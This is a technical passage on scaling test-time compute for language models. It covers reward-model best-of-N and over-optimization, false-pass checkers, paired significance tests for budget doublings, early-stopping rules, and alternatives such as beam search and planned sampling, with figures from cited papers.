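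The tests covered 15 models with starting temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. With 40 votes, the method raised accuracy, averaged over the starting temperatures, by 0.2 to 2.2 points. Its best result was between 0.2 points worse and 1.7 points better than the best fixed temperature's. That difference was usually under half a point, so the method mainly makes up for a poor starting temperature.

One weakness is that the method works the same way whether the leading answer is right or wrong. If a wrong answer is slightly ahead of the right one, lowering the temperature will often strengthen the wrong answer. On the question with six routes to the right answer, lowering T from 0.8 to 0.7 would turn a narrow lead for the right answer into a lead for the wrong one.

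## Adding candidates when a reward model picks the answer

Best-of-N returns the candidate that the reward model scores highest, so a correct answer can win even if it would lose a majority vote, but so can a single overrated mistake. In the bike-trip example, best-of-N returned the right answer from the first four candidates and a wrong one from all eight, because the reward model overrated candidate 5. Adding candidates tends to raise both the highest correct score and the highest wrong score, and whether it helps depends on which rises faster.

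### Reward over-optimization

The problem appeared as soon as researchers began to rank candidates with trained models. On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy with their verifier rose until there were about 400 candidates per problem, then declined. They suggested that a large enough pool contains wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they picked a smaller model's top-scored candidate from larger pools, that model's score kept rising, but the large model's score for the same choices could peak and then fall. Researchers call this reward over-optimization or reward hacking.

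Audrey Huang and colleagues analysed the trade-off mathematically in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). A larger pool is more likely to contain a good candidate, but it also gives the reward model more chances to make a serious error. Their remedy, inference-time pessimism, limits how far a high score can raise a candidate's chance of selection. They proved that the method's performance doesn't get worse as the budget grows.

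### A contest between two top scores

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes best-of-N on questions with a right answer as a contest between correct and wrong candidates. If a model solves a question with probability p, a budget of N gives about Np correct candidates and N(1 − p) wrong ones. The scores of the correct candidates follow one distribution, and the scores of the wrong candidates follow another. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct candidate beats the highest-scoring wrong one.

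Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy if a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With very many candidates, the highest correct score and the highest wrong score both come from the upper tails of their distributions, and typical scores no longer matter. These two conditions give four patterns, and the table shows when each occurs if both sets of scores follow normal distributions with different spreads.

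| Pattern as N grows | Higher average score | Wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Correct candidates | Correct candidates |
| Delayed gain (accuracy falls, then rises) | Wrong candidates | Correct candidates |
| Gain then loss | Correct candidates | Wrong candidates |
| Steady loss | Wrong candidates | Wrong candidates |

If the scores of correct and wrong candidates are equally spread, the group with the higher average wins at every budget. The third pattern is over-optimization. The reward model scores correct candidates higher on average, so a few candidates help, but its scores for wrong candidates vary more, and as more are added, some wrong candidates eventually outscore every correct one.

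The argument doesn't depend on normal distributions. The highest of many draws from almost any smooth distribution follows one of three standard forms, and Yano and colleagues derive conditions for all three. They also show that accuracy approaches 100% much more slowly with an imperfect scorer than with a perfect checker, even when it improves steadily. The chance of failure shrinks exponentially with N for a perfect checker, but only roughly as a power of N when scores are normally distributed.

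### The turning point

The highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). Let the subscripts c and w stand for correct and wrong candidates. The two top scores are level when

μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n)

Solving for n gives the turning point:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Suppose correct candidates score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and the wrong candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the correct candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, the turning point n* is exp(1/0.18), or about 259. If it is 0.6, n* is exp(1/0.32), or about 23. This small change in spread reduces n* more than tenfold because the difference between the two spreads is squared inside an exponential. An estimate of n* from a few dozen scores is therefore likely to have a large error.

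The formula gives a rough scale, not the best budget. It ignores p, and √(2 ln n) overstates the top score. The next table shows accuracy calculated directly from the two distributions for a question the model solves half the time.

| Budget | Equal spreads (both 1) | Correct spread 0.7, wrong spread 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% |
| 16 | 86% | 77% |
| 64 | 92% | 75% |
| 256 | 95% | 69% |
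| 1,024 | 97% | 60% |

In the last column, accuracy peaks at around 16 candidates, although n* is 259. Accuracy starts to fall once a very high score is more likely to belong to a wrong candidate than a slightly lower score is, which happens long before the two top scores are level. Yano and colleagues found that n* agreed well with the best budget in simulations with normally distributed scores, but in this example it is far too large.

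The second row shows why choosing a reward model from a small trial is risky. The reward model in the last column is slightly more accurate than the one with equal spreads when there are two candidates, but 26 points less accurate when there are 256. Even the better one is far less accurate than a perfect checker, which would fail on this question only once in 65,536 tries with 16 candidates.

### Scores from real reward models

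Yano and colleagues tested the theory on the 10,000 candidates per question that Brown and colleagues released. They used 2,878 problem-model pairs from GSM8K, MATH, CodeContests and the formal proof dataset MiniF2F. They scored the candidates with six recent reward models and estimated accuracy at each budget by drawing candidates from the pool 1,000 times.

The averages fit the third pattern. Six reward models each scored three sets of questions and candidates, giving 18 combinations. Correct candidates had the higher mean score in all 18, and wrong candidates had the larger variance in 16. In 71% of individual problems, the correct candidates had a higher mean and the wrong ones had a wider spread.

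Even so, overall accuracy kept rising. The table shows best-of-N accuracy for four of the reward models, first on all problems and then on those the researchers classified as cases of reward hacking.

| Reward model | All: 32 | All: 512 | All: 8,192 | Hacking cases: 32 | Hacking cases: 512 | Hacking cases: 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6% | 35.5% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
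| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 26.1% | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 33.5% | 37.3% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| Allen AI Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 17.4% | 5.7% |

One explanation is that many turning points lie beyond any practical budget. On GSM8K, for example, two reward models both gave wrong candidates a wider spread of scores than right ones. Putting their published averages into the formula gives a turning point of about 22 candidates for RAMO, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, and one in the billions or higher for Skywork's Llama 3.1 8B model. The Skywork model separates the average scores of right and wrong candidates much more clearly, and the difference between its two spreads is smaller relative to that gap.

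These estimates are crude, partly because real scores aren't quite normal. For RAMO's scores of correct MATH candidates, a normal distribution passed a test of fit on 47% of problems, and a more flexible, skewed distribution passed on 81%. Many of the score distributions have a longer tail on the low side, which affects the average and spread but not which candidate scores highest.

The sharp falls among the hacking cases also call for some caution. A budget of 8,192 uses most of a pool of 10,000 candidates, so the result for each problem depends heavily on the single highest-scoring candidate in the pool. The group is also certain to show a decline because it includes only problems where accuracy falls. The test is good evidence that over-optimization happens on individual problems, but for these four reward models, over-optimization did not lower overall accuracy at any budget in the table.

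The steady rise differs from Brown and colleagues' own result, in which best-of-N levelled off around 100 candidates. Better reward models may explain some of the difference, and the mix of problems may explain more, since the pool includes weak models such as Pythia that need many attempts to produce any correct candidate. For the best of the four reward models, eight doublings from 32 to 8,192 candidates added 6 points, or about 0.75 points per doubling.

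### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Some checkers only pass or fail a candidate. A user can then keep sampling until one passes, and false passes set the limit on accuracy. Suppose a checker passes every correct candidate and a share ε of the wrong ones. The share of passing candidates that are wrong is

(1 − p)ε / (p + (1 − p)ε)

The formula doesn't include the budget N. More attempts raise the chance that some candidate passes, but not the chance that a passing candidate is correct. The table uses ε = 5%.

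| Chance that one candidate is correct | Average attempts until one passes | Share of passing candidates that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 5% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 31% |
| 1% | 17 | 83% |

A checker that is reliable on easy questions can be nearly useless on hard ones. If many candidates fail before one passes, that suggests the question is hard and the passing answer is less trustworthy.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on the HumanEval and MBPP programming problems. They used the original unit tests as the checker, then used the much larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test suites to decide whether a program was correct. The weaker a model was on single answers, the more often its passing programs were wrong. For many weak models, programs that passed the original tests were still less accurate than GPT-4o's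 with one attempt and no tests, so no amount of sampling could bring those models up to GPT-4o's accuracy.

The researchers also explain why programs that pass on later attempts are less likely to be correct, even though each attempt is independent of the last. Early attempts solve most of the easy problems, so the problems left after several failures are mostly hard. Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval treats 58% of problems as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. In the model, a quarter of wrong programs pass. These values give the following results.

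| Attempt | Problems still open | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes | Wrong share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 33.1% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 62% |

The middle columns show shares of all problems. With unlimited attempts, the model returns a correct program on about 72% of them and a wrong one on the other 28%. With a perfect checker, it would return a correct program on all of them.

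Accuracy never falls in this example, because a wrong program only ever replaces having no program. Extra attempts do harm when a wrong program is worse than none, for instance because it puts a bug into software that people use. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best budget in the table is two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the best budget is one attempt, and if it does ten times as much, the user shouldn't use the model at all.

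In the experiments, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best budget was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. For some models, including the Code Llama family, the share of false passes rose slowly, and larger budgets helped when the penalty was small. All the evidence comes from short programming problems with human-written tests. The formula applies to any pass-or-fail checker, but the right budget depends on how often a given checker passes wrong answers.

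Rao, Yu and colleagues (*Mining or Synthesis?*, 2026) found the same trend in mathematics while selecting solutions to train a model on. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both a passing and a failing solution. At smaller budgets, every solution had failed. Human experts and two language models judged a sample of the passing solutions, and the table shows the share that the experts and each model judged wrong.

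| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The share rises with the number of attempts for every judge, but the language models found at most about half as many errors as the experts. Rao and colleagues blame lucky guesses, in which faulty reasoning ends at the right answer. Such a solution is a poor training example but does no harm to someone who needs only the final answer, so the percentages probably overstate the errors in final answers.

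In a second experiment, the researchers replaced 20% of the reference answers with 0 to test the effect of errors in the answer key. With a larger budget, Llama 3.1 8B more often produced a solution that the checker accepted because it matched a false reference. This happened on 4.3% of the samples with two attempts per problem and on 28.1% with 16.

### What each doubling buys

Tang and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with larger budgets when a modern reward model scores the candidates. Before testing CarBoN, their method for adjusting the model partway through the budget, they ran ordinary weighted best-of-N on MATH-500 at T = 0.8, the value they chose from their temperature sweep. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model that rates each step of a solution, scored the candidates from 0 to 1. The researchers used the last step's rating as the score for the whole solution. The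 table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.0 | 44.6 | 47.8 | 48.6 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.8 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 61.6 | 61.8 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 56.4 | 57.6 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 73.6 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |

The table contains 20 doublings of the number of candidates, five for each model. Accuracy rose in 18 of them. It fell by 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math between 32 and 64 candidates, and by 0.4 points for Qwen2.5 between 128 and 256. Changes this small can easily be due to chance. Averaging over the four models reduces this noise, and the averages can be compared with the paper's results for plain best-of-N.

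| Doubling | Average gain, weighted best-of-N | Average gain, plain best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 1.75 points | 1.10 points |
| 16 to 32 | 2.35 points | 0.95 points |
| 32 to 64 | 0.65 points | 0.60 points |
| 64 to 128 | 0.90 points | 0.25 points |
| 128 to 256 | 0.15 points | 0.05 points |

With weighted best-of-N, the first two doublings together added 4.1 points and the last three only 1.7, though the gains didn't shrink at every step. Each doubling also adds twice as many candidates as the one before. The first adds eight per question and the last adds 128, and the first raised accuracy almost 190 times as much per extra candidate. Across 500 questions, the last doubling took 64,000 more candidates for each model and produced, on average, less than one more correct answer.

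Plain best-of-N gained about half as much over the whole range, 2.95 points compared with 5.8. Qwen2.5-Math often gave the right answer, but its top-scored candidate was correct no more often with 256 candidates (70.8%) than with eight (71.0%).

Weighted best-of-N adds up the scores of candidates that give the same answer, so one overrated candidate affects it less. If a share p(a) of the candidates give answer a, and their average score is r(a), the total for that answer is about N × p(a) × r(a). With enough candidates, the method returns the answer with the highest p(a) × r(a).

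Suppose 30% of the candidates give the right answer, with an average score of 0.8, and 40% give the same wrong answer, with an average score of 0.5. Majority vote returns the wrong answer. Weighted best-of-N returns the right one, because the right answer's total score is proportional to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the wrong answer's to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If the wrong candidates averaged 0.65, the wrong answer's figure would rise to 0.26 and it would win.

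Adding candidates does not change these products, so weighted best-of-N has a ceiling, as majority voting does. Its ceiling is higher than majority voting's when the reward model usually gives right answers better scores. The ceiling explains why the gains fade even though larger pools contain the right answer more often.

### Spending half the budget on calibration

CarBoN changes what the model samples to try to get past the plateau. It samples half of the candidates, fits a temperature and a correction called a shift vector to the top-scoring quarter of them, and uses both to sample the other half. The shift vector is a list of numbers that the model adds to its internal state just before it computes the token scores, at every position in the solution, which favours some tokens over others. The fit takes 100 rounds of adjustment for each question, using token scores saved from the first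 half, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Weighted best-of-N then chooses among the candidates from both halves.

| Model | Ordinary, 256 candidates | CarBoN, 64 candidates | CarBoN, 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.8% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.2% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 62.2% | 62.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 76.8% | 77.2% | 77.8% |

With 256 candidates, CarBoN gained 1.0 to 2.2 points, more than the ordinary method gained on average from the last two doublings of its candidate count. With 64 candidates, it matched the ordinary method's accuracy with 256, which the researchers describe as a reduction of up to four times. However, the ordinary method's accuracy rises so slowly at these candidate counts that any small gain in accuracy looks like a large reduction in candidates.

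The saving in time is much smaller because fitting takes time too. With 256 candidates, CarBoN took 2.3 to 2.7 times as long as the ordinary method. With 64 candidates, it took 8% to 41% less time on three models than the ordinary method did with 256, but 14% more on Llama 3.2 1B.

CarBoN has few samples to calibrate on when the budget is small. With eight candidates, it draws four and fits its adjustment to the best one. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 55.0% with calibration and 56.4% without it, while the other three models gained 0.6 to 1.0 points.

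Tang and colleagues prove that calibration raises a lower bound on the expected reward, provided that it makes the highest-scoring answer more probable. The proof does not cover accuracy. If the top-scored candidates share a mistake, calibration makes that mistake more common, and the MATH-500 experiments show only that calibration helped more often than it hurt. On AIME 2024, with 256 candidates, each of two Qwen2.5-Math models solved seven of the 30 problems with calibration and six without it.

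### Scoring each step

Best-of-N uses as much compute on a solution that goes wrong in its first line as on a good one. Step-level beam search avoids this by dropping weak partial solutions. Tang and colleagues ran it with the same reward model on MATH-500.

| Model and method | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, weighted best-of-N | 42.0% | 44.6% | 47.8% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, beam search | 56.0% | 58.4% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
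| Llama 3.2 1B, calibrated beam search | 57.2% | 60.0% | 62.2% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, weighted best-of-N | 73.6% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, beam search | 79.0% | 79.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, calibrated beam search | 78.6% | 79.6% | 81.2% | 82.8% |

Beam search with a budget of eight beat weighted best-of-N with 256 candidates for both models. It also kept improving where best-of-N had flattened, gaining more than a point for each model between budgets of 32 and 64. The budgets aren't equivalent, because beam search calls the reward model at every step instead of once per solution. These extra calls matter because the reward model has 7 billion parameters and the models generating the solutions have only 1 to 1.5 billion, so scoring can take more compute than generation.

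Chatziveroglou (2025), in *A\*-Decoding*, tries to reduce both costs. The method adapts A*, a classic algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network. Each partial solution has an estimated cost, and the search always extends the cheapest one, wherever it is in the tree:

1. The model writes several possible next steps for the chosen partial solution.
2. The reward model gives each extended solution a score r between 0 and 1. Its estimated remaining cost is h = 1 − r.
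3. The cost so far, g, grows by the amount that h has fallen since the previous step, or stays the same if h has risen.
4. The search next extends the partial solution with the lowest g + h, and stops when the one it picks is complete.

When the score improves, steps 2 and 3 cancel because h falls and g rises by the same amount. When the score drops, h rises and g doesn't change. The total cost is therefore the starting cost plus every drop in score along the way. A solution scored 0.6, 0.9 and then 0.8 has a higher total cost than one that stays at 0.6, despite its better current score. The search favours solutions whose scores never fall, and returns to an older branch when the current one's score drops.

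The method caps how many partial solutions it keeps at each depth, so the total number of branches grows in proportion to the length of the solution. Without this cap, the number would multiply at every step.

Chatziveroglou tested the method on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 with Llama and Qwen3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. It matched the accuracy of best-of-N and of particle filtering, another step-level method, with up to three times fewer tokens and up to 30% fewer calls to the reward model, though typical savings were smaller. The main experiments used the same reward model as Tang and colleagues because an earlier comparison had found that it benefited most from larger budgets. A less accurate reward model could hurt this kind of search more than best-of-N, because a low early score can end a good solution before it reaches an answer.

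## Testing whether a doubling helped and deciding when to stop

The later doublings of a budget often change accuracy by a percentage point or less, which is small enough to be chance. A fair test compares both budgets on the same questions and counts how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. If the gain is too small or takes too much computation, the user can keep the smaller budget, stop early on questions that don't need all of it, or use the computation another way.

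### The test procedure

1. Fix the selection rule, including how it breaks ties and what it returns when no candidate has a readable answer.
2. Tune the temperature for the planned budget on separate questions.
3. Draw the largest budget once for every test question, and save each candidate's text, final answer, score and length.
4. Calculate accuracy at each smaller budget by resampling the saved candidates.
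5. Compare the budgets question by question.
6. Set the gain against the added tokens, including any that the scorer uses.

The selection rule comes first because it can determine whether extra candidates help at all. Hariri and colleagues applied several rules to the same 80 candidates per question from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, whose single answers were correct 75.6% of the time on 120 competition problems. Majority vote scored 78.3%. Choosing the candidate with the highest total log-probability scored 77.5%, but choosing the one with the highest average per token scored only 65.8%. Unlike the average, the total favours short candidates, because every extra token lowers it.

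For the resampling in step 4, Hariri and colleagues averaged over 2,000 random subsets of the saved candidates in one experiment. But a pool of 64 contains only one set of 64, so the estimate at the full budget depends on a single draw. Saving 128 or more candidates gives a steadier estimate at 64.

The last step requires counting all the added computation, including scoring. Going from 32 to 64 candidates on 500 questions, at 1,000 tokens per candidate, takes 16 million extra tokens. If this produces five more correct answers, that is 3.2 million extra tokens for each, not counting scoring. Doubling the budget doubles the work for a scorer that rates candidates one at a time, while a scorer that compares every pair goes from 496 comparisons per question to 2,016.

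### A one-point gain on 500 questions

Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 61% when the budget doubles from 32 to 64.

| | Right with 64 | Wrong with 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Right with 32 | 291 | 9 |
| Wrong with 32 | 14 | 186 |

The doubling fixed 14 questions and broke 9, a net gain of five. The other 477 questions had the same result at both budgets, so they say nothing about which is better. If b questions improve and c get worse out of Q, the standard error of the gain is

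√(b + c − (b − c)²/Q) / Q

With b = 14, c = 9 and Q = 500, the standard error is 0.96 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to +2.9 points, so the result doesn't show that the doubling helped. McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion. If each of the 23 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 9 would occur about 40% of the time.

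Pairing the results by question still makes the test much more sensitive. Treating 60% and 61% as results from two separate sets of questions would give a standard error of 3.1 points, three times the paired one.

The interval also includes gains that might be worth having, so the test doesn't show that the doubling was useless. If results for the two budgets differed on the same share of questions, a test would need about 3,600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one percentage point.

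Resampling scores each question as a fraction correct instead of right or wrong. For example, the rule might be right in 70% of the sets of 32 and 85% of the sets of 64, a gain of 15 points on that question. The overall gain is the average over questions, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the per-question gains divided by √Q. A bootstrap over questions gives a similar figure. Hariri and colleagues caution that this bootstrap accounts for variation from the choice of questions but not from drawing new candidates, so an important result warrants an independent rerun.

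### What small benchmarks can resolve

On a 30-question AIME exam, a doubling that fixes five questions and breaks none raises accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, but McNemar's test still gives a p-value of 0.06. To reach the usual threshold of 0.05, the doubling would have to fix at least six questions and break none, a gain of 20 points. A late doubling is unlikely to gain that much, so a single exam can't show whether it helped.

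The minimum of six questions applies to a benchmark of any size. It equals 5 percentage points on Hariri and colleagues' 120 problems and 1.2 percentage points on MATH-500.

In Tang and colleagues' MATH-500 results with weighted best-of-N, the last two doublings provide little evidence of improvement. Going from 128 to 256 candidates changed the number of correct answers by only one or two for each of the four models, too few to pass the test. Going from 64 to 128 changed it by 1, 3, 4 and 10. Only the gain of 10 could pass, and only if no more than 20 questions in total switched between right and wrong.

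Budgets several doublings apart are easier to compare. The same four models answered between 16 and 44 more questions correctly with 256 candidates than with 8. A user who can't detect a difference in accuracy between 128 and 256 candidates may still be able to detect one between 32 and 256, and can then choose the smallest budget whose accuracy is close enough to the highest.

### Why more candidates barely sharpen a benchmark score

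Sampling 10,000 candidates per question gives a very precise score for those questions, but most of that precision doesn't carry over to predicting accuracy on other questions of the same kind. The chosen questions may be unusually easy or hard, and extra candidates don't show whether they are.

Bay and Yearick measure this with the effective number of samples, a formula from survey statistics:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

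Here n is the number of candidates per question, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same question. ρ is 0 if every question is equally hard and 1 if the model always solves some questions and never solves the rest. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ. The table uses ρ = 0.5 and a 500-question benchmark on which the model is right half the time.

| Candidates per question | Effective number | Standard error of the score |
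|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.2 points |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.8 points |
| 16 | 1.9 | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 1.6 points |

One attempt at each of 2,000 questions would use the same number of attempts as the second row and give a standard error of 1.1 points.

Bay and Yearick estimated ρ for two Llama 3 models on GSM8K and MATH, using the 10,000 candidates per question that Brown and colleagues released. Their estimates ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, so 10,000 candidates provide about as much information as 1.6 to 2.5 independent ones. Treating even 256 candidates as independent would make a confidence interval about 11 times too narrow.

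This limits measurement, but extra candidates still raise coverage. The correlation comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and one attempt doesn't make the next more likely to repeat its result. Bay and Yearick found a correlation of only 0.0007 between separate runs on the same question.

The limit also matters less when comparing two budgets on the same questions, because much of the variation in question difficulty cancels out. Extra candidates can then make the comparison noticeably more precise.

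### Stopping early on each question

A fixed budget gives an easy question as many candidates as a hard one. A stopping rule evaluates the candidates as they are generated and ends sampling when additional candidates seem unlikely to help.

Hariri and colleagues describe two simple stopping rules for majority voting. Adaptive-Consistency estimates the probability that the leading answer really is more common than the runner-up, and stops when this passes a threshold. After four votes to none, the probability is 97% if every split between the two answers was equally likely beforehand. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency stops when every candidate in a recent group gives the same answer. Both rules estimate how the full vote would end, so they can't raise the maximum accuracy of majority voting. If the most common answer is wrong, stopping early usually returns the same wrong answer from fewer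 candidates.

#### Stopping when the scores look risky

Yano and colleagues designed a rule for best-of-N that needs no correct answers. It tries to stop before an overrated wrong candidate wins:

1. Draw at least 32 candidates and score them.
2. Fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores. Treat the one with the higher average as the correct candidates and the other as the wrong ones.
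3. If the lower distribution has the wider spread, use the averages and spreads to estimate the turning point n*.
4. Stop if the number of candidates has reached n*. Otherwise draw more and repeat the fit, up to the full budget.

The table shows the computation saved and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary best-of-N.

| Reward model | Saved, budget 512 | Change in accuracy | Saved, budget 8,192 | Change in accuracy |
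|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 21.0% | −0.2 | 27.6% | 0.0 |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 15.4% | −0.2 | 21.0% | +0.1 |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 21.3% | −0.3 | 27.9% | −0.1 |
| Allen AI Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0% | −0.1 | 32.0% | +0.7 |

With a budget of 64, the rule saved only 5% to 9%. At 512, ordinary best-of-N could save as much as the rule by using a smaller budget for every question. Interpolating between the published budgets, I estimate that it would score within about 0.1 points of the rule for all four reward models. The rule has a clear advantage only at 8,192 candidates with the Allen AI reward model. On the problems where that model's errors lowered accuracy, early stopping raised accuracy from 5.7% to 11.6%.

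The second step can swap the labels on the two distributions, because wrong candidates had the higher average score on 11% of problems. In most of these cases the rule doesn't stop, because the lower distribution is also the narrower one. On 1.4% of problems, it could stop just before accuracy would have recovered. Requiring the averages to differ by at least 1 point cuts that share to 0.4%, but it also reduces the share of problems where the rule could help from 71% to 57%.

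#### Stopping when temperatures agree

Wu and colleagues built an early exit for mixed-temperature sampling. It stops sampling once the candidates at every temperature largely agree on the same answer. The table shows how much total computation this saves compared with sampling at all temperatures.

| Model | AIME 2025 | Hard MATH problems | Hi-ToM | Coverage lost on Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
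| Qwen3-8B | 31.6% | 54.4% | 78.7% | 1.0 point |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.5% | 49.5% | 32.8% | 5.5 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.2% | 36.3% | 78.3% | 13.0 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.0% | 26.0% | 32.4% | 1.0 point |

No model lost coverage on AIME 2025 or the MATH problems. Skipping the lowest three of the 12 temperatures saves 25% by itself. Beyond that, the agreement test saved nothing on AIME for Qwen3-0.6B and less than 10 percentage points for the other models. It saved much more on MATH, where many questions were easy for the larger models.

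Qwen3-1.7B's loss on Hi-ToM suggests that agreement across temperatures is a useful sign of an easy question only if the model is usually right when its candidates agree. A trial on labelled questions can show whether this holds before the rule is used.

#### Stopping when confidence drops

DeepConf, published in 2025, can also abandon a candidate partway through. As Hariri and colleagues describe it, the method first draws some complete candidates and uses the model's confidence in their tokens to set a threshold. It then stops generating a later candidate if the model's average confidence over a window of recent tokens falls below the threshold.

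The complete candidates limit the savings. If 16 candidates in a budget of 64 are complete, the method can save at most 75% of the tokens, assuming equal lengths. Stopping 24 of the other 48 halfway through would save 19%.

Confidence may be least reliable on hard questions, where extra candidates matter most. Wu and colleagues found that correct candidates tended to have lower entropy, and so higher confidence, on easy and medium questions. On one hard AIME problem, where two of 1,024 candidates were correct, the correct ones didn't always have lower entropy. Two candidates are too few to establish a pattern, but a confidence threshold could discard a rare correct solution. They also considered using entropy to decide which questions to stop sampling, but it varied too much between benchmarks to set a general threshold.

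A stopping rule needs a live test as well as a replay of saved candidates. Hariri and colleagues point out that filtering finished candidates can change the answer but can't reduce the number of tokens used to generate them. The live test should count the initial candidates, abandoned text and every call to the scorer.

### What to try instead of another doubling

#### A better scorer

The gap between coverage and accuracy shows how much a better scorer could improve accuracy using the candidates already drawn. Hariri and colleagues measured this gap with 80 candidates per question on 186 recent competition problems. Their scorer, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rated each candidate on its understanding of the problem, its reasoning and the support for its conclusion.

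| Model that wrote the candidates | Coverage | Accuracy of the top-scored candidate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 94.6% | 86.6% | 8.1 points |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 72.6% | 58.1% | 14.5 points |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.9% | 75.8% | 16.1 points |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.5% | 81.7% | 11.8 points |

At high effort, a perfect scorer would raise accuracy by 11.8 points without any new candidates. If another doubling removed 15% of the remaining misses, coverage would rise by about 1 point, and accuracy might rise by less with the current scorer.

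The scorer was less accurate at telling correct candidates from wrong ones when its own model, Qwen, had written them. A random correct candidate outscored a random wrong one about 88% of the time for gpt-oss's candidates and 74% of the time for Qwen's. A scorer from a different model family may therefore be worth trying, though Qwen's mistakes could simply be harder to detect.

#### Longer reasoning

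In the same table, raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort per candidate from low to medium increased the accuracy of the chosen answer by almost 18 points. Going from medium to high added another 6 points, even though coverage rose by less than 2, so right answers also became easier to select.

A fair test of different effort levels holds the total number of tokens constant. If a high-effort candidate uses four times as many tokens as a medium-effort one, the test should compare 16 high-effort candidates with 64 medium-effort ones. The length limit may also need to rise, or some high-effort candidates will be cut off before they reach an answer.

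#### Planned approaches

Independent candidates often repeat the same approach. *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces PTTS, a method in which a planner model writes four different solution outlines together and a second model writes a full solution from each. PTTS repeats this process 16 times to produce 64 candidates.

One version of PTTS uses an untrained base model as the planner, because reasoning models tended to start solving the problem instead of listing several approaches. Another version trains the planner with reinforcement learning and rewards it when at least one of the four solutions is correct. During training, the researchers cut solutions off at 4,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 in the tests. With a higher limit, the solver could abandon a bad plan and still find the answer, and the planner would be rewarded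 anyway.

The researchers tested PTTS on MATH-500, three years of AIME and another competition. The table shows average coverage with ordinary sampling and with the trained planner.

| Model | Ordinary, 64 candidates | Planned, 32 candidates | Average gain at 64 | Largest gain at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.8% | 58.3% | 6.4 points | 13.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 65.1% | 3.6 points | 6.7 points |

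For both models, 32 planned candidates covered more questions than 64 ordinary ones. The largest gain, 13.4 points, is less certain than the averages because it is only about four questions on a 30-question exam. Across all 90 AIME problems, the smaller model gained 8.8 points, or eight problems.

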